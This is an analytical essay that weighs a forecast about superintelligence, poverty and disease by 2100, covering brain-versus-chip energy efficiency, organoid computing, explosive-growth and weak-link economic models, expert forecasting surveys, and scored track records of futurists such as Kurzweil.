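brain: 20 ÷ 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 20 femtojoules

B200: 1,000 ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵) = 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 440 femtojoules

On these figures, the brain is about 22 times as efficient. Smirnova and colleagues estimated that it was a million times as efficient, and almost all of the difference comes from two choices. They assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, a thousand times Carlsmith's figure. They also compared it with Frontier, a supercomputer they rated on high-precision scientific arithmetic, which takes about 43 times as much energy per operation as the B200's arithmetic. Multiplying 22 by 1,000 and 43 gives roughly a million.

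Nobody knows which figure for the brain is right. Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals that arrive at synapses, the connections between neurons. There are perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of these a second, and he allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He gives a probability of under 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second.

| Operations a second needed to match a brain | Brain's energy per operation | Power B200 chips would need |
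|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2,000 femtojoules | 4.4 watts |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 20 femtojoules | 440 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.2 femtojoules | 44 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁸ (Smirnova and colleagues) | 0.02 femtojoules | 440 kilowatts |

In the first row, the chip is already more efficient than the brain. In the third, the brain is 2,200 times as efficient, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity for one artificial brain would cost only $4.40 an hour. Real systems use more power than the table shows, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and also need cooling.

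Zhou and colleagues reject comparisons like this because neurons don't do arithmetic and scientists don't fully understand how they compute. Carlsmith's estimate partly avoids this problem because it concerns how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's tasks, regardless of how neurons compute.

A brain's efficiency also says little about the efficiency of a machine with brain cells in it. Cortical Labs advertises systems that need "minimal energy", but Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 22.7 watts for a CL1. That is slightly more than a human brain uses, for about 200,000 neurons:

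CL1: 22.7 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 10⁻⁴ watts per neuron

brain: 20 ÷ 86 billion ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per neuron

The machine uses about half a million times as much power per neuron as a brain does. Most of that power must go to the electronics and to keeping the cells alive, so larger cultures should use much less power per neuron. But nobody has yet built a biological computer that shows the promised saving.

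### How much further silicon can improve

Ordinary chips will eventually reach a physical limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. A B200 uses about 150 million times as much energy per operation, though the real gap is smaller because one operation erases many bits.

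Landauer's limit also applies to brains. If each operation erases at least one bit, a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations a second, which is one reason Carlsmith doubted the very high estimates of the brain's computing power.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calculated that if the energy efficiency of chips continued to double every 1.57 years, as it had from 1946 to 2009, they would reach Landauer's limit between 2031 and 2076. The range is wide because the date depends on how many bits a chip erases in each step.

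Chips will probably stop improving well before that, because they spend so much energy moving data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules and fetching a single bit from memory at about 5,000. It estimates that conventional chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient as they were then. Newer chips have already achieved some of that gain. If a hundredfold gain remains, the B200's 440 femtojoules would fall to 4.4, less than a quarter of the central figure for the brain.

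A hundredfold gain takes 6.6 doublings. Chips would reach the limit in about 2046 at one doubling every three years, or in about 2060 at one every five years. A forecast for 2050 could therefore assume that ordinary silicon would keep improving for most of the period, but a forecast for 2100 could not.

A limit on chips' energy efficiency would not by itself stop AI from advancing. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one B200 already performs enough operations for two brains, although it would also need enough memory and the right software. Developers could still add chips and improve algorithms after efficiency stopped rising. They could also use reversible computing, which has no known minimum energy use because it avoids erasing information, though it would require very different circuits.

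Energy becomes a serious problem only at very large scale. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, a billion AI workers would need 44 terawatts on today's chips, about twice the world's total energy use. With the hundredfold gain in energy efficiency, they would need 0.44 terawatts, about an eighth of the electricity the world now generates.

### What living tissue can't easily do

Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chips switch billions of times. The brain makes up for this by processing many signals at once, so slow neurons don't prevent intelligence. But they would make it hard to run a system built from neurons at 10 to 100 times human speed, as Amodei's scenario requires.

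A culture's lifespan also limits how much experience it can gain. Technicians feed the neurons in a rack of 20 CL1s in Singapore every three days, and the cells last up to six months, according to RTVI's *Подлинный сдвиг*. If a culture needed 32 years of experience to become fully productive, as Cotra assumed for a person, it would have to live at least 64 times as long. Neurons in a body can live for a lifetime, so better life support might solve this.

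Getting information in and out is also difficult. The CL1 has 59 electrodes, or one for every 3,400 neurons. Larger arrays provide thousands of channels (*Beyond Silicon*, 2026), but even those would be very few for a culture the size of a brain.

The most serious drawback is that nobody can copy a trained culture. A company can train an AI model once and run it on a million chips. To copy what a culture has learned, researchers would have to measure the strength of every connection and then grow another culture with connections of the same strengths. Zhou and colleagues could reuse their best settings, but they still had to train each new culture on the task.

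The brain's ability to learn from few examples is probably a better argument for biological computing than its low energy use. Smirnova and colleagues calculate that a person playing Go for five hours a day would take more than 175 years to experience as many games as the AI system AlphaGo trained on. But the advantage may come from how the brain learns rather than what it is made of. If researchers work out how it learns, they might be able to run the same method on silicon and copy the result.

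### Whether the tissue could feel anything

Kagan told Scientific American that DishBrain's neurons showed no signs of consciousness. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) urge caution in *Playing Brains*. They argue that, if its creators' assumptions are right, DishBrain's design might risk causing artificial suffering, because the training relies on stimulation that the cells supposedly act to avoid. Smirnova and colleagues want ethicists and members of the public to take part in organoid research from the start.

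A few hundred thousand cells in a dish are unlikely to suffer in anything like the way humans do. But the concern would grow as the technology advances, because researchers hope to make organoids more capable by making them larger and more like brains. A culture able to run superintelligence would be very hard to dismiss as mere tissue, and governments might forbid it for that reason.

### The biological part of the sample claim

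It seems reasonable to give a one or two per cent chance that living neurons will do most of the computing in the leading AI system by 2100. Biological computing has one advantage over quantum computing, which is that we already know from human brains that neurons can support general intelligence. But developers would have to give up speed, long life and the ability to copy a trained system, and the energy they saved in return might be small. The chance would rise if researchers found a way to copy a trained culture of neurons, or if matching the brain turned out to take far more than 10¹⁷ operations a second.

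The sample claim is true if superintelligence runs mainly on either biological or quantum computers by 2100. Adding the few per cent for quantum computers to the estimate for biological ones gives about a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who counts brain-inspired silicon as "biological" could reasonably give a much higher figure, but would be forecasting something different.

Living neurons could help end disease without running any AI. Researchers at the National University of Singapore hope to use their CL1s to model brain diseases and test drugs on human cells, according to RTVI. David Haussler, who worked on the pole-balancing study, says its goal is to advance brain research and treatment, not to replace computers.

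## Estimating gains in wealth, health and life satisfaction

Whatever hardware superintelligence runs on, the sample claim also needs people to become much richer and healthier. Economists usually track wealth through GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Small differences in yearly growth add up to very large ones over decades:

size of the economy = starting size × (1 + growth rate)^years

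| Growth per year | Years to double | Growth from 2025 to 2050 | Growth from 2025 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.9-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 3.5% | 20 | 2.4-fold | 13-fold |
| 5% | 14 | 3.4-fold | 39-fold |
| 10% | 7 | 11-fold | 1,300-fold |
| 30% | 2.6 | 700-fold | 350-million-fold |

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect the US economy to grow 2.5% a year around 2050, or 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. LEAP's experts expect 5% growth in advanced economies if progress is rapid. A smaller group of writers expects 30%, which they call explosive growth.

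Growth of 30% a year could not last until 2100. If energy use rose as fast as output, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth within about 35 years. But ten years at that rate would make the economy 14 times as large, so anyone who forecasts explosive growth should say how long it will last.

### Why growth might explode

For most of history, a larger harvest fed more people, and more people had more ideas, some of which led to larger harvests. This loop accelerated growth over the centuries, but it broke down around 1900, when people who became richer began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that AI could restart it, because a richer economy could buy more AI workers and so add labour the way it adds factories and machines.

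Their simplest model treats every input, including workers, as a kind of machine:

Y = A × K^b

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, A is the quality of technology, and b is how strongly output responds to more machines. Growth keeps accelerating if:

b + r > 1

Here r is the return on extra research after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the same ratio that researchers use for AI software. For the US economy as a whole it is only about 0.32, so better technology alone could not keep growth accelerating. Machines that build more machines make up the difference. If twice as many machines produce twice as much, b is 1 and the total is 1.32. Even with b at 0.7, growth would accelerate.

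Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could be explosive without any new technology, provided AI workers are cheap enough. Rearranged, their condition gives roughly:

growth = 30% × (s ÷ 0.20) × ($15,000 ÷ c)^0.7

Here s is the share of income that the economy invests, and c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work. The $15,000 figure for c is based on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, 10¹⁵ operations a second, and on chip prices when the figure was calculated. At that cost, an economy that invests 20% of its income grows by 30% a year.

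The result depends heavily on c. If matching a person takes ten times as much computation, c is $150,000 and growth falls to about 6%. Giving every AI worker a $100,000 robot body would cut growth to about 7%. Both growth rates would be lower after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out chips. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect chip prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold increase in computation after about eight years.

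One objection is that more workers don't necessarily make anyone richer. If a country's population doubles, its output may also double, leaving income per person unchanged. AI workers don't need food or housing, so people would get the extra output, but they might not want a hundred times as much of what they already buy. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this objection has some merit, but reply that raising everybody to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times without any new inventions.

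They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak.

### Why weak links might prevent it

A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one person could use in the 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen nearly as much. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. When every task is necessary, the tasks that improve least, which economists call weak links, limit overall productivity.

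Take a firm that designs and builds houses. Design accounts for a third of its costs and building for two thirds. Let D be the amount of design it can do and B the amount of building, both set at 1 today. A simple weak-link production function for its output, Y, is:

1 ÷ Y = (⅓ ÷ D) + (⅔ ÷ B)

If AI lets the firm do ten times as much design, output rises by only 43%. With unlimited design, it rises by 50%. Doubling the amount of building would also raise output by 50%, with no change in design.

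This formula assumes a particular answer to how well one task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is ½ in the example. The lower σ is, the more the weak links matter. If AI does a share *a* of the economy's work without limit, and the people and machines that used to do it stay idle, output is multiplied by:

[1 ÷ (1 − a)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

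If they all move to the remaining work and are equally good at it, output rises by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − a).

| σ | A third automated, others idle | A third automated, others move | 90% automated, others idle | 90% automated, others move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 3.4-fold | 5.1-fold | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

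Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the cautious version, in which displaced workers stay idle. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is ½. They put work that people could do remotely on a computer at a third of GDP, and an unlimited amount of it would raise GDP by 18–19% if σ is 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that people and machines move to the remaining work, so automating 90% of tasks gives a hundredfold gain if σ is ½, compared with tenfold in the cautious version.

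Much of the dispute depends on whether an accountant who loses her job to AI can become an electrician or a nurse. Some could, after training, but many would retire or do the new job less well, so the truth lies somewhere between the two columns.

The value of σ is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but these measure how easily machines replace workers across the economy. Some of that replacement happens because firms automate more tasks, so the figure for substituting one task for another could be lower, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

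#### What happens over time

The formula gives a one-off gain. To see how growth might change from year to year, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. They ran it under two assumptions.

If machines keep improving at their usual pace in American business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite incomes are impossible, so the model is no longer useful by that point.

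The faster scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, but US growth averaged about 2.4% from 2021 to 2025. Its dates are therefore probably too early, even if the pattern is right.

Long-run growth depends heavily on the tasks that AI never learns to do. Jones and Tonetti suggest a few candidates, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of tasks always need people and σ is 0.3, unlimited automation of the other 95% makes the economy about 3.6 times as large. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model. If AI learns to do those tasks too, growth explodes. In the slower scenario, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so GDP figures from 2050 might not show which one the world is on.

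Much of this depends on measurements of past automation that nobody had made before. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement". The estimates imply that machines in private business have become better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that figure falls to 0.1 points. Such an error would change the forecast dates but not the general argument about weak links.

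### What Karger and colleagues found

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked four groups to forecast the US economy. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
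- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth in the late 2040s.

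| Group | People | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Karger and colleagues calculate from economists' forecasts that US GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion if AI progresses rapidly, compared with $43.7 trillion in the all-things-considered forecast. The rapid-progress figure is 25% higher, a difference about equal to the economy's growth since 2016.

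The economists gave several reasons for expecting such small gains from highly capable AI. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. An ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Power stations and data centres also take years to build. The respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

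Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about AI's economic effects by splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts into parts. For the late 2040s, about 75% of the variation came from each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, 19% from different views of what growth would be in the same scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely rapid progress was.

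The forecasts for 2030 show why. Economists expected growth of 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, so shifting 30 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid raises a growth forecast by only about 0.2 percentage points. But within the rapid scenario alone, the economists' ranges typically ran from 1.2% to 5.5%.

However, the scenarios only describe AI up to 2030. Two economists could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether AI will improve for another twenty years. In the forecasts for 2050, that would count as a disagreement about economics, although it is about AI. The finding is therefore more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that two people might imagine different abilities under the same label. They doubt that this explains much of the disagreement, because the written answers showed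 a broadly similar understanding of the scenarios.

### Who would get the gains

GDP doesn't show who receives the money. Karger and colleagues report that economists expected the median US household to earn $100,000 in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with $93,175 in their all-things-considered forecast. The economy would be 25% larger than in that forecast, but median household income would be only 7% higher. The AI experts expected faster growth than the economists did but a lower median income, $95,000.

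One cause is the share of output that goes to workers, which was about 55% in 2025. The rest goes to people who own companies, land and machines. Economists expected that rapid AI progress would reduce the workers' share to 45% by 2050, while AI experts expected 40%. Karger and colleagues also cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which growth exceeds 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Widespread poverty could then accompany fast growth.

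LEAP's survey from 16 June to 7 July 2026 also covered other countries. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The forecast for emerging and developing economies, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, was close to 6%. The experts saw a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth in advanced economies and at least 11% in developing ones.

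Poorer countries would still grow faster than rich ones, but they would catch up more slowly than at recent rates. If recent rates continued for 25 years, advanced economies would grow to 1.6 times their starting size and developing ones to 2.9 times, so developing economies would grow 79% relative to advanced ones. If advanced economies instead grew 5% a year and developing ones 6%, that relative gain would be only 27%. Some of the panel feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Factory jobs have long been a common way out of low-paid farm work.

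Ending poverty by 2100 doesn't require explosive growth. Someone who lives on $2 a day needs slightly more than four times as much to pass the World Bank's $8.30-a-day poverty line. That person's own income would have to grow 1.9% a year to get there in 75 years, or 5.9% a year to get there in 25, so the goal looks much harder for 2050.

The sample claim also depends on the growth reaching the poorest people, and this part is weaker. Longview Philanthropy puts the cost of keeping everyone out of extreme poverty for a year at $258 billion, which is less than 0.3% of the world economy. People haven't shared that much so far, and a larger economy alone may not persuade them to.

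### From discovery to better health

LEAP's health forecasts are optimistic compared with the past but more cautious than the sample claim. With rapid progress, deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall by nearly 6% a year, to 500,000 in 2050, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress. If that rate of decline continued, the three diseases would kill about 25,000 people in 2100. That is close to the illustrative threshold for "ended disease" used earlier, but the figure covers only these three diseases.

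The median forecasts of life expectancy in the United States in 2100 were 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress, up from 79 in 2023. These figures are how long a newborn would live on average if that year's death rates never changed. The rapid-progress forecast is a rise of 16 years over 77 years, only a little more than the 13 years Americans gained in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. Further gains will probably be harder, because preventing a child's death adds decades to a life, while curing one illness at 85 may add only a few years.

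Even when asked to suppose rapid progress, LEAP's experts forecast a life expectancy of 95, which means that disease would still kill nearly everybody. If accidents and violence were the only causes of death and killed one person in a thousand each year, people would live about 1,000 years on average.

#### Where the time goes

A discovery has to pass through several stages before it saves many lives. Researchers test a new drug on cells and animals, then on small groups of people for safety, then on larger groups to see whether it works. Regulators review the results. Factories have to make the drug, governments or patients have to pay for it, and clinics have to deliver it. The times below are invented to show how the delays add up.

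| Stage | Without AI | AI speeds up discovery tenfold | AI also halves the trials | AI also halves the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a promising drug | 5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Trials and approval | 8 years | 8 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Reaching most patients | 12 years | 12 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| Total | 25 years | 20.5 years | 16.5 years | 10.5 years |

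Making discovery ten times faster saves less time than halving the rollout time. If only discovery sped up, researchers would need to start by mid-2029 for a drug to reach most patients by 2050, but could start in 2079 for it to do so by 2100. These delays are therefore a serious objection to forecasts for 2050 and a much weaker one to forecasts for 2100, though some diseases may need several rounds of discovery and testing, each building on the last.

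AI could increase the number of new treatments without shortening trials, by choosing better drug candidates. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments.

For the three infectious diseases, the main delays come after the trials. Many of LEAP's forecasters doubted that AI-discovered drugs would be a key factor in the near term, and blamed continuing deaths on inadequate health systems and poverty. A patient who lives a day's journey from a clinic, or who can't afford to miss work for treatment, won't benefit much from a better drug unless it is also easier to deliver. A single-dose vaccine could make a large difference, for instance, but another course of daily pills might not.

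Several forecasters thought AI might reduce these deaths mainly by reducing poverty. The health forecast would then depend on the forecast for growth in poor countries, where the panel expected smaller gains from AI than in rich ones. Within the United States, many also expected people with higher incomes to gain more years of life. Others thought AI would address the main causes of death in ways that most Americans could use, or pointed out that people in places such as Monaco already live much longer.

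### Why life satisfaction might stay flat

The Gallup World Poll asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. The world average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely moved in more than a decade. Most of LEAP's median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid, and none was above 6.1. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expected average satisfaction in the US in 2050 to be slightly lower with rapid progress (6.5) than with slow progress (6.7).

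The forecasters reasonably doubted that AI would change the world's average life satisfaction much, because the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and recent inflation had hardly changed it. Some also expected the new wealth to go to a few people, or feared a "crisis in human purpose" if people no longer had work to do.

But AI could benefit people even if the score stayed flat. If medicine and technology improve, people may imagine a better life at the top of the ladder and give themselves the same number as before. The average also leaves out anyone who has died. If AI saved a million people a year and they were as satisfied as everyone else, the score wouldn't change.

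LEAP asked experts how much US chatbot users would need to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert put the average at about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Little of that value appears in GDP when the service is cheap or free. These figures are experts' predictions of what users would say, and a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the average.

The panel's forecast may also be too pessimistic. Americans rate their lives at about 6.7, well above the world average, and people in rich countries generally give higher scores than people in poor ones. If developing countries became several times richer by 2100, the world average would be unlikely to stay near 5.5. LEAP's figures for 2040 don't test this, because much less growth can happen in fourteen years.

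### Whether the panels or the optimists are right

No group in the survey by Karger and colleagues came close to forecasting growth of 30% a year, but some individuals did. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a superforecaster who took part explains a forecast of 32% a year for the US between 2030 and 2050. At that rate, the economy would be about 260 times as large after twenty years, compared with 1.6 times as large at the superforecasters' median of 2.5%.

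The blogger thinks the others relied too much on history, and Karger and colleagues accept that this is possible, since the survey showed past data prominently. Many of them may also have imagined that AI would advance quickly until 2030 and then stop. The blogger also doubts that slow adoption will matter as much as it did with electricity. Old factories had to rebuild their production lines around electric motors, but a new company run mostly by AI could take customers from existing companies without waiting for them to change.

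The blogger also objects to who answered the survey. Karger and colleagues sampled about 2,200 people from the AI industry, and 30 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Employees who expected AI to change everything within a few years may have been the least willing to spend a day answering questions. The survey team adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but it could not adjust for how busy people were or what they believed.

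In response, some of the economists on the panels pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, each of which looked revolutionary at the time. New companies run by AI would still need buildings, electricity, permits and customers. And if AI can't do some essential part of the work, adding more AI won't help much. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to this last point.

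Governments could also delay the gains from AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation might delay explosive growth but is unlikely to prevent it, because so much money and military power would be at stake. They cite England, which banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Machines and workers were smuggled out anyway, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. But England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners, which is much harder than restricting the use of AI in a country's own hospitals and courts.

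The weak-link formula tests the economists' forecast against a model that sceptics accept. The economists expected rapid progress to make the economy 25% larger in 2050. With σ at 0.3, AI would produce that gain by taking over about 40% of today's work if everyone it replaced stayed idle, or 14% if they all found equally productive work. Yet in the rapid scenario, AI can already do most tasks better than people and just as cheaply by 2030, and the economists expected it to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050. For AI that capable, their 3.5% growth forecast looks too low unless companies hand over much less of the work than AI could do, or something else goes badly wrong.

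At the optimists' figure of 32% a year, the economy would double every two and a half years, so mines, power stations and factories would have to expand at about that pace too. The blogger replies that manufacturing can grow by well over 20% a year, but a single industry can do that by drawing workers and materials from other industries, which the whole economy can't do. Growth that fast across the economy would require robots that could build more robots with almost no human help, and people would have to build the first few million.

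By July 2026, the fastest scenario from Jones and Tonetti had growth reaching 13% by 2040, up from just under 10% in their March version. That month, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecast at least 30% by 2040, mainly because the blogger expected automation to happen sooner. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his argument as a reason to expect small effects in the medium term. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing.

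The panels probably have the better argument for the next ten to fifteen years, because people will still do many essential tasks and most of the machines that could replace them don't exist yet. The optimists' case is stronger for a world in which AI and robots can do everything, since nobody has explained convincingly why growth would stay near its old rate there. For 2050, LEAP's 5% growth seems a more sensible central forecast under rapid progress than 3.5% or 30%, but the one-in-ten chance it gives to growth of 10% or more is probably too low.

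## Learning from the record of past forecasts

Checking how earlier long-range forecasts turned out can help readers decide how far to trust a forecast for 2050. Few futurists have made enough dated predictions to score, but Kurzweil has, and the scores for his predictions range from 7% to 94%.

### Why Kurzweil's scores differ so much

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 of them entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning only a few years early, or 86% in total. Earlier that year he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 correct or nearly so, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

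For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies predictions about AI, divided Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 predictions. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, and a separate group of volunteers gave harsher ratings. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

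Kurzweil's lowest score, 7%, comes from Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had made predictions that were too vague to score or were mostly about years still to come.

| Grader | Predictions | Judged right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
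| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | The same, for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105, for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, various dates | 7% |

Vague wording explains part of the spread. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 "three-dimensional chips are commonly used". He marked this as true because manufacturers already stacked circuits vertically in most image sensors and in most chips with tiny moving parts. John Rennie, writing in IEEE Spectrum, marked it as wrong because such chips were still a niche product. He cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach about 25% of the memory market by 2015 and only 6% of the rest. Kurzweil's essay cites a similar forecast of 6% for one type of 3D chip. The two men largely agreed about the chips but disagreed about what counts as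 "commonly" used. A threshold such as "at least a fifth of all chips sold in 2009" would have settled the dispute.

Graders also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives a score of 50% if the halves are counted separately. A grader who treated them as a single prediction about intelligent roads would mark it false. Counting predictions separately can also lower a score. Several of the failures for 2019 concerned virtual reality, so Kurzweil lost several points for one mistaken belief about that technology.

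A forecaster's score also depends on which predictions are assessed. When a blogger listed seven that seemed wrong, Kurzweil fairly objected that he had made more than a hundred. Luu used a list compiled by Wikipedia's editors, which probably favours striking claims over dull ones. An easy set of predictions would raise the score. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for betting against other people's bold claims.

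The volunteers' scores are more believable than Kurzweil's own, since he had a reputation to protect. But nobody measured how hard the predictions were, so we can't tell whether 42% is a good score.

### How the predictions failed

Luu's account of Kurzweil's errors is more useful than the 7% figure. He found that Kurzweil tended to "round up" data to fit a theory of accelerating progress. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. By then, people's remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged.

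According to Luu, the real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The American figure therefore had to rise fivefold in a decade, not twofold, and the data showed no sign of this. By 2016, Kurzweil expected that rise by 2029 instead of 2011, so his date had slipped eighteen years in fifteen years. This is a reason for some suspicion of the sample claim's promise to end disease, especially if the forecaster has promised something similar before.

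*The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) was more favourable. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb used only their nonfiction, and Karnofsky considered only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He chose writers who were famous for their stories to avoid selecting people who had become famous for being right.

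Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend supported it). Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Karnofsky thought Asimov's successes were far from obvious. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, helped somewhat by safe predictions such as that nobody would invent time travel. He also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it, along with cancer and tooth decay, so a grader who found only one of these statements could have marked him right or wrong depending on which it was.

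Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", based on the same volunteer assessments that others consider embarrassing for Kurzweil. He was asking whether long-range forecasts are good enough to take seriously, which is a lower standard than reliability. If forecasts about difficult questions are right half the time, that is enough reason to prepare for an outcome but not to assume it will happen.

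The average also covers types of prediction that differ in accuracy. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, formed by reading many old forecasts, that futurists were fairly good at judging what technology would make feasible, but were often too optimistic about the timing and showed little ability to predict long-term social consequences. If that is right, the weakest part of the sample claim is the step from what superintelligence could do to the end of poverty.

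### Whether anyone can evaluate long-range forecasting

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, which needed to know how much weight to put on forecasts of ten years or more. He examined past studies and commissioned a new one, but concluded that he could learn little from any of them, for seven reasons:

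- Many forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 promised "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which could mean a single universal vaccine or just wider use of ordinary ones.
- The data may not exist. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources gave figures only for other years.
- Forecasters rarely give probabilities, so nobody can tell a confident mistake from a cautious one.
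- There is usually no simple method to compare them with, such as extending the existing trend.
- They often have little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody behind the best-known studies ever went back to check the results.
- Few studies can show which methods made some forecasts better than others.
- Old forecasts may differ too much from today's, both in subject and in method.

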